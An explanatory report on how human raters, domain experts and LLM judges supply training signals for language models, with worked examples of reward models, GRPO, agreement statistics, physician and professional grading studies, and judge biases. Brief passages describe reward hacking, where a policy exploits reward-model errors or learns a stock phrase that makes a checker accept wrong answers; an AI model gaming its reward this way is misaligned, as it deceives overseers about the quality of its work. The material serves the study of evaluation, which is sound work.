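# Language models and human experts as evaluators in AI training, and how their expertise limits the training signal

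## How does a judgment become a training signal?

A large language model learns language in pre-training by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Pre-training alone does not produce a model that reliably follows instructions or declines to help with a crime, so developers add a stage called post-training. In much of this stage, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The evaluator may be a person or another model. The scores or preferences that reach the algorithm are the training signal.

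For some tasks, a short program can score the output by comparing an arithmetic answer with the known correct one, or by running code against tests. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. Much of what people ask of a language model can't be checked this way. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors sorted requests that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, and about 57% fell under open-ended generation and brainstorming. No program can verify whether a summary keeps the point of the original, or whether a treatment plan suits the patient. A person or a model has to read the output and judge it, so the training depends on what that evaluator can notice. Feedback from people or models remains the predominant way of training on such tasks, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM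 Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

### Early history

The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on goals whose reward is hard to write down, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, trained a second network to predict the choices, and used its predictions as the reward. About an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter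 model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to instructions in general, with about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used a language model instead of people to judge which answers are harmful, but kept people to judge which are helpful.

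None of the three projects with human labellers selected domain experts, meaning people with professional training in the field an output is about. Christiano and colleagues deliberately used non-experts. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that the general public can understand, and Ouyang and colleagues screened labellers for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. The early successes are therefore mostly evidence about tasks where a careful ordinary reader can tell better outputs from worse ones.

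### From a preference to a score

A rater's choice between two answers can be recorded as a preference pair, which consists of the question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

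A single pair is no help with any other question, so developers collect many thousands and train a reward model on them. This is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' written answers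 averaged zero.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable. It does this by reducing the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l) for each pair, where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the rejected one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label pushes the two scores apart or together. If the model already scores the Ramaphosa answer 1 point above the Zuma answer and the rater agrees, the loss is 0.31 and the push to widen the gap is 0.27. If the rater has missed the change of president and picks Zuma, the loss is 1.31 and the push to close the gap is 0.73. The wrong label here therefore pushes 2.7 times as hard as the right one. Enough right labels will outweigh an occasional mistake, but not one that most raters share.

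The formula also fails to separate ignorance among the raters from closeness between the answers. If 46 out of 100 raters notice a serious error in answer B and choose A, while the other 54 notice nothing and choose at random, about 73 of the 100 will choose A. The reward model then arrives at a gap of 1, exactly as it would if all 100 had seen a slight difference in quality. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate however large the difference is. This accounts for inattention but does little about errors that cluster on the hard pairs.

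### From a score to a changed policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward model now stands in for the raters. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, in the early work usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of answers that score well. For InstructGPT the reward model's training set held 33,000 prompts with human rankings, and the reinforcement stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. A rater's judgment thus ends up governing answers that no rater ever sees. The reward normally includes a charge for moving away from the starting model:

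R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability the current policy gives the answer, and π₀ the probability the model gave it before this stage. If the policy becomes ten times as likely to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β. Without such a penalty, the policy can drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data and raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

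Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this loop but changes the source of the preferences. Bai and colleagues gave a language model a conversation, two candidate answers marked (A) and (B), and a principle for choosing the less harmful one. They used the probabilities the model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label, so a label could be 0.8 for one answer and 0.2 for the other, rather than a simple choice between them. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

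An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates another model's outputs. Developers can also use its scores directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports results comparable to human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, and better results when the judge scored each answer directly during training. Both tasks again require little specialist knowledge. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the judge grades each answer from 0 to 9, and the reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4. An LLM judge is cheaper and faster than a person, but it has its own biases.

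With a verifiable reward, a function checks the answer instead of a person or a judge model. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a setup that keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checks. These checks are less subjective than a rater, but they also make mistakes. For example, a rule that looks for "1/3" will reject "12/36". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics training set in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct.

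### Scoring answers in groups

Much recent training, with judges and with automatic checks alike, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy gives several answers to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), the evaluator scores each, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. Each answer then receives an advantage:

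advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the answer, and a negative advantage lowers it. Training also limits the size of each update, as PPO does, and often penalizes drift from the reference model.

In a group of four answers with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two accepted answers get +1 each and the two rejected answers get −1 each. The table shows the case where one of the accepted answers is wrong, and compares what the policy receives with what an evaluator without errors would have given it.

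| Answer | In truth | Evaluator's score | Advantage | Advantage with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | wrong | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. The grading error also weakens reinforcement of the right answer, whose advantage falls from 1.73 to 1 because it is no longer the only answer in its group graded correct. Since a single advantage applies to the whole answer, training reinforces the faulty step in answer 2 as much as the sound steps around it.

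Scores of 9, 9, 3 and 3 produce the same four advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a severe judge and a lenient one give the same signal if the relative gaps between their scores are the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an advantage in GRPO measures only an answer's value relative to other answers to the same prompt. This suits reward models, because only the differences between their scores are meaningful. Four equal scores give no signal, because every distance from the mean is zero. An evaluator who cannot tell the answers to a hard question apart therefore contributes nothing on that question if the scores are equal, and noise if they differ.

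### Measuring an evaluator

Researchers assess an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with those of another evaluator or with a gold standard, the judgment they treat as correct for the experiment. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two evaluators agree. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

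Such percentages flatter the evaluators, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If chance agreement is one half, the contractors' 72.6% agreement becomes a kappa of about 0.45. The correction for chance is larger when one verdict is common. Two graders who each accept 80% of answers will agree on 68% by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Kappa measures only agreement, so two graders who share a misconception can reach a kappa of 1.

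The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Overall accuracy can hide both. If 90 of 100 answers are right, an evaluator that accepts all 100 is 90% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%. The rates matter most on hard questions. If only 10 of 100 answers are right, an evaluator that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will accept 18 wrong answers and 9 right ones, so two thirds of what it accepts is wrong.

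Training can still work with a checker that makes mistakes if every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Cai and colleagues show that when errors are random in this way, an answer's average score is (1 − FPR − FNR) × truth + FPR, where truth is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, right answers average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The errors weaken the signal, but it still favors right answers, as it does whenever the two rates add up to less than 1. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers violate the condition, for instance when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely, and a policy can learn to use such a phrase.

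When an evaluator gives graded scores, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right answers score 9 and 6 and two wrong ones score 7 and 3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so only those pairs matter for training. A judge that gives high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones can have a respectable AUC over a mixed test set and still be useless for choosing among several attempts at one question.

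## How much does expertise add to a human evaluator's judgment?

The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no such test and produced none of the training data. The unscreened group agreed with each other more often, on 77.3% of comparisons, so high agreement is a poor sign of competence.

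Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the others. Most of what a reward model learned from one set of contractors therefore applied to the next, presumably including any mistakes they shared, which new raters from the same pool can't expose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those people.

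### What sways raters apart from correctness

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines which errors affect a rater's overall score. Crowd workers marked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. A regression estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and that factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had written lowered it much less. The crowd workers also agreed least about factual errors, which usually have to be looked up, whereas anyone can see a refusal. On a scale that corrects for chance, as kappa does, their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

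Inattention doesn't explain this. As a check, the study included some texts that answered a different prompt from the one on the screen, and the crowd workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms, so being off topic shouldn't have mattered. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of quality and then find errors to match it.

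In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models answer either with great authority or with great caution. The three researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves, 300 for each type of error, to estimate the real error rates. The crowd workers often missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. This may be because better answers sound more confident, but the missed errors are harder to explain that way because the researchers checked the answers independently.

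The researchers were not specialists in the subjects of the texts, but they had more time than the crowd workers, took more care and knew better what to look for. Any rater who actually checks can therefore gain some of the advantage that people credit to experts.

### Where specialist knowledge matters

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) directly compares subject-matter experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models at classifying texts according to written coding rules. On texts where the language models agreed with each other, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. On texts where the models disagreed, agreement among the experts fell to 60%, and agreement among the non-experts fell similarly. Across three studies, there was no sign that the non-experts disagreed with the original expert annotations more than they disagreed among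 themselves. Expertise added very little to this task, probably because the raters had both the text and the rules in front of them.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, has the opposite design. Its title describes the questions as "Google-proof", meaning they are meant to be too hard for a clever person to answer with a web browser. An evaluator without training in the field can then judge little except how plausible an answer sounds, and Hosking and colleagues found crowd workers least reliable in that situation. A benchmark like GPQA avoids the problem because experts settle the answers in advance. They can't do this for open-ended medical, legal or financial work, so someone has to judge each output.

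Even for a single group of experts, reliability depends on what they judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on how far each one soothes, reframes or endorses. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The last figure is very uncertain because there were so few replies (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64), but the same two experts made all the ratings, so a difference in their training can't explain the drop.

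### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built with physicians, provides a large public record of expert judgments on model outputs. It consists of health conversations and rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. To test its automated grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and most cases had two physician graders.

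The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two graders would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, pooled over all criteria. HealthBench also reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to an evaluator's performance on "met" and on "not met", so that doing well on the more common verdict isn't enough for a high score. Physicians measured against each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1, the automated grader, scored 0.709 against the physicians. It matched them about as well as they matched each other, which reflects the physicians' disagreement as much as GPT-4.1's ability.

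Borgohain and Mariathas found little evidence that finding better physicians would improve such data. Differences between individual physicians, such as one being stricter than another, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Dropping the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who graded within their own specialty did no better than others, but this test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

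Physicians disagreed most about middling answers. They split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts on an answer were favorable, and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this difference is mathematically inevitable, since unanimous verdicts leave no room for a split, but a weaker version of the pattern remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for it. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports a similar pattern. Two separate groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions on the same answers, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. They often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but didn't state a medication limit or when to seek emergency care.

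Experts are most reliable when one answer is plainly good and another plainly bad, but training often requires closer comparisons. Methods such as GRPO compare several answers from one model to the same prompt, and these tend to be of similar quality. Clear differences also become rarer as the policy improves.

### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends expert grading to 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, with the request and reference files in hand. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

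Each verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so a tie against a clear preference counts as 0.5. The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader as only five points short of the human level, but the gap is proportionally larger after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Two graders tossing coins would reach 50%, and two choosing at random among all three verdicts would reach 56%. Above those baselines, the automated grader's agreement with the experts is between two thirds and three quarters of the experts' agreement with each other.

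The agreement rate among experts also gives an estimate of how reliable one expert's verdict is. If we assume that nobody declares a tie and that every comparison is equally hard, 70.8% agreement means that about 82% of experts side with the majority on any given pair. The majority verdict of three experts would match that wider majority about 92% of the time. An expert's first assessment of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, so three assessments take about five and a half hours of professional time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to re-examine cases where GPT-5 had lost to a human, 23% of the new ratings favored GPT-5's work.

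As with the physicians, agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's.

Several successors appeared in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which sets assignments of up to eight hours in simulated workplaces. The best model completed 12% of the work. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis criticised the original GDPval for its 71% agreement among experts and for supplying every necessary detail in the prompt, when finding those details is much of a real job. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) that OpenAI uses an internal GDPval v2 with longer projects in consulting, finance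 and design.

### When the expert's own answer is worse

Physicians who wrote answers with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in a version set up for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Some caution is warranted because OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models, and because a rubric that awards points item by item may favor long, thorough answers over the short ones a busy doctor writes. However, about a third of the conversations came from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, which should have helped the physicians.

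In a second comparison, OpenAI asked doctors to answer representative health questions and had a separate panel of physicians compare their answers with those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model in ChatGPT. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated the model above the doctors on accuracy, communication and completeness, Search Engine Journal reported in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. OpenAI has not published this work for outside review. A fluent, confident style may also have swayed the panel, as it did Hosking's crowd workers.

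If results like these hold up, expert demonstrations lose much of their value for training, because a model that learns by imitating the physicians' answers would get worse. Expert comparisons can remain useful for longer, because people can often recognise an answer better than one they could write, as the panel appears to have done.

A more demanding test, which HealthBench also used, is to give physicians the model's answer and ask them to improve it. Once their edits stop raising the score, either they can find nothing wrong or their corrections do as much harm as good. Either way, an expert's correction can no longer serve as the gold standard. The model's answer may still be wrong, because physicians also wrote the scoring criteria, and an error that physicians generally overlook would lower neither the model's score nor their own.

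### Error, ambiguity and differences of view

More expertise would settle only some disagreements between evaluators. Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child with a fever, and two physicians reach opposite verdicts on a model's answer. If one of them misremembered the maximum dose, more expertise would correct the error. It wouldn't help if both know the pharmacology but the question is ambiguous. For example, the parent may have left out the child's weight, so one physician grades the answer for a typical six-year-old and the other marks it down for not asking. More expertise also wouldn't help if both have all the facts but legitimately differ about how much risk to accept, so that one would send the child to a doctor today and the other would wait until tomorrow.

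Errors certainly account for some of the disagreement between experts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. On cases of atypia, a borderline condition, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. A pathologist who contradicts herself was wrong at least once, but the mistake may be a slip that a second look or a second opinion would catch, rather than a gap in her knowledge. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so it is unknown how many of their disagreements came from slips.

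The evidence on ambiguity is better. In a separate process, physicians sorted some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians thus disagreed about twice as much when information was missing, but unsettled medicine made no difference. The second finding is surprising, possibly explained by physicians who know a question is open also agreeing that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Consistent with this, criteria about hedging produced the least disagreement of any theme.

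If adding the missing details lowered the disagreement rate in the third row to that of the first, the overall rate across these 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. That would remove roughly three in ten disagreements without making any physician more expert. However, the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement from case to case.

Unclear instructions to the graders cause similar trouble. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting models to professional fields, recommends checking draft guidelines against a list of known weaknesses before any expert sees them, because experts otherwise interpret the same instructions differently and their time is expensive. This check is sensible, but the HealthBench data suggest it has limits. Which criterion was being graded explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the difficulty seems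 to come from applying a particular criterion to a particular answer, for instance when the answer implies a warning without stating it, and guideline writers can't foresee every such case.

Differences of view are the hardest to measure because they have no gold standard. HealthBench lists risk tolerance and communication style among the reasons its physicians disagreed. In GDPval, graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, so vague requests can't account for most of their disagreement. The graders weighed structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two accountants could therefore notice the same things in a pair of reports and still prefer different ones.

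A single reward score represents such differences poorly. If half the experts strongly prefer the cautious ibuprofen answer and half strongly prefer the relaxed one, the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score, as if the experts were indifferent. If 70% prefer caution, the cautious answer scores 0.85 higher. If a policy starts out giving each answer half the time and is then fully optimised for these scores with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, it will give the cautious answer more than 99.9% of the time. The minority's view almost disappears from the model's behavior, although nobody has shown it to be wrong.

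### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

Mathematics should be the easiest case for expert judgment because a proof is either valid or not, but models can now produce proofs faster than experts can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An independent advisory group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

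OpenAI began making corrections almost at once. On October 7 it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the argument of one and affected two related ones. It also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, which draws on Retraction Watch. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only the faults found so far.

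A computer can do part of the checking. OpenAI released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a version. The logic of these results is much more reliable, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result is new or important. OpenAI has said that the results without a Lean version could contain errors, as Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. When the manuscripts came out, nobody had independently verified the claims.

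If each family has one main result, around 216 of these results have no formal proof. Major results usually take months or years to review. Even at one month of a specialist's time each, which is fairly optimistic, reading these 216 would take 18 years of expert work, compared with about 650 hours of computing for the model. The work also can't be divided freely among experts, because a specialist in operator algebras can't stand in for one in number theory. A developer who wanted to train on such proofs would have expert verdicts for only a small fraction of them and would have to rely on formal checks or another model for the rest.

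Mathematicians also cannot check how OpenAI obtained the results. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has released neither the prompts nor the model. Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating that claim as unverified until others can reproduce it, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

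Some of the papers are unintelligible even to experts who try to read them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper that supposedly solved one of his favorite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it, though the proof may still be correct. The same mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model already available to the public, about the results. Its answer called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination, a claim that would take a specialist to check.

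## How does a language model judge, and what distorts its verdicts?

The mathematician who asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts was informally using it as an LLM judge. In training, developers standardize the request so that software can extract a verdict and turn it into a reward. The judge receives instructions, the original question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict, often after a written critique.

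### Judging formats and scores

The standard formats come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference solution to compare against. Pairwise comparison is better at separating similar answers, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Comparing every pair in a group of 64 answers, the size DeepSeek used for GRPO, takes 2,016 judgments, while grading each answer once takes 64.

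A reference answer can help a language model judge, even if the model wrote it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a solution it had written earlier without seeing the candidate answers. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so seeing the wrong answers had misled it.

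A judge that gives whole-number grades produces many ties, which carry no signal in GRPO. The probability-weighted grade that Liu, Yu and colleagues used as a reward avoids most of these ties:

score = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is a possible grade and p(x) is the probability that the judge prints it next, rescaled so that the probabilities of all grades add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 10% chance of a 6, 60% of a 7 and 30% of an 8, and gives answer B 30%, 60% and 10% for the same grades. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but A's expected score is 7.2 and B's is 6.8, so training can favor A. However, the average doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are, so a judge that splits its probability evenly between 2 and 8 gives the same score as one that puts it all on 5. The method also helps less when the judge writes a critique first, because the critique tends to leave nearly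 all the probability on one grade.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. Developers can also fine-tune a model on judgments. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained two judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million samples. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets that people or strong models had labelled. The researchers created the rest by inserting errors into correct outputs, such as adding an extra argument to a function call, or by having 12 models answer questions with known solutions. The judge then produced four verdicts on each sample, and the researchers trained it to imitate one of the correct ones, usually together with its critique.

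This procedure checks the verdict but not the critique. When choosing between two answers, a judge that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries, so FARE must have learned from some bad critiques that happened to reach the right verdict.

Reinforcement learning can train a judge to reason before giving its verdict, because the verdict is easy to check when the better answer in a pair is already known. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and deducted 0.5 for badly formatted output. The training algorithm, GRPO, then reinforced whatever reasoning had led to a correct verdict, even if the verdict was a lucky guess.

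JudgeBench requires a judge to make the right choice in both presentation orders, so guessing would score 25%. FARE-20B scored 64.3%, compared with 60.0% for J1-70B, a larger judge trained by reinforcement learning, and 59.4% for gpt-oss-20B, an open model of FARE's size without specialised training as a judge. GPT-5 scored 84.9% with only a prompt. Specialised training can therefore improve a small judge, but a much stronger general model still scores higher.

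Language models judge more accurately when they reason first, even without special training. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, switched the reasoning mode of small Qwen 3 models on and off. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10.5 percentage points and took 1.8 times the computation. Showing it seven worked examples instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. On safety, however, written criteria (a rubric) worked better than reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on the hard chat comparisons with or without reasoning.

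### Agreement with people

LLM judges became popular largely because of one study that compared them with human judges. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (81%).

Those figures exclude ties, and the study counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. This removed more than a third of the votes in the comparison with GPT-4. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, against 33% for random verdicts. GPT-4 still matched the human level, but that level was much lower. Agreement also depended on the models being compared, rising from about 70% for models of similar quality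 to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Easy comparisons therefore make GPT-4 look like a better evaluator, as they did for physicians and GDPval's professionals.

Agreement on a benchmark doesn't show that a judge's labels are good enough to train on. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues treat the effect of a judge's bias on the trained model as a separate question. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where AI labels matched human ones on summaries and dialogue, found that a policy could improve on its supervised starting point even when that same starting model supplied the labels. So on tasks like these, the judge doesn't have to be stronger than the policy.

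### Bias and ignorance

A judge may prefer the answer "the square root of 36 is 7" because it fails to detect the mistake. If it can identify the right answer but picks the wrong one because that one cites an impressive book, it is biased. Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to measure only this kind of bias. They took pairs of answers with a known human preference and added an irrelevant feature that favored the worse answer, such as extra length, a confident tone or a note that 90% of people prefer it. They then measured the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. Verdicts that were wrong before the change are excluded.

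| Judge | All 12 biases | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Majority opinion | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus-7B (fine-tuned judge) | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 19.5% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 22.6% | 25.4% |

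The newer general models do far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though each still has a weakness. They date from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026. Accuracy does not reliably predict robustness. Two reward models with the same accuracy on the unmodified pairs, about 83%, had bias rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

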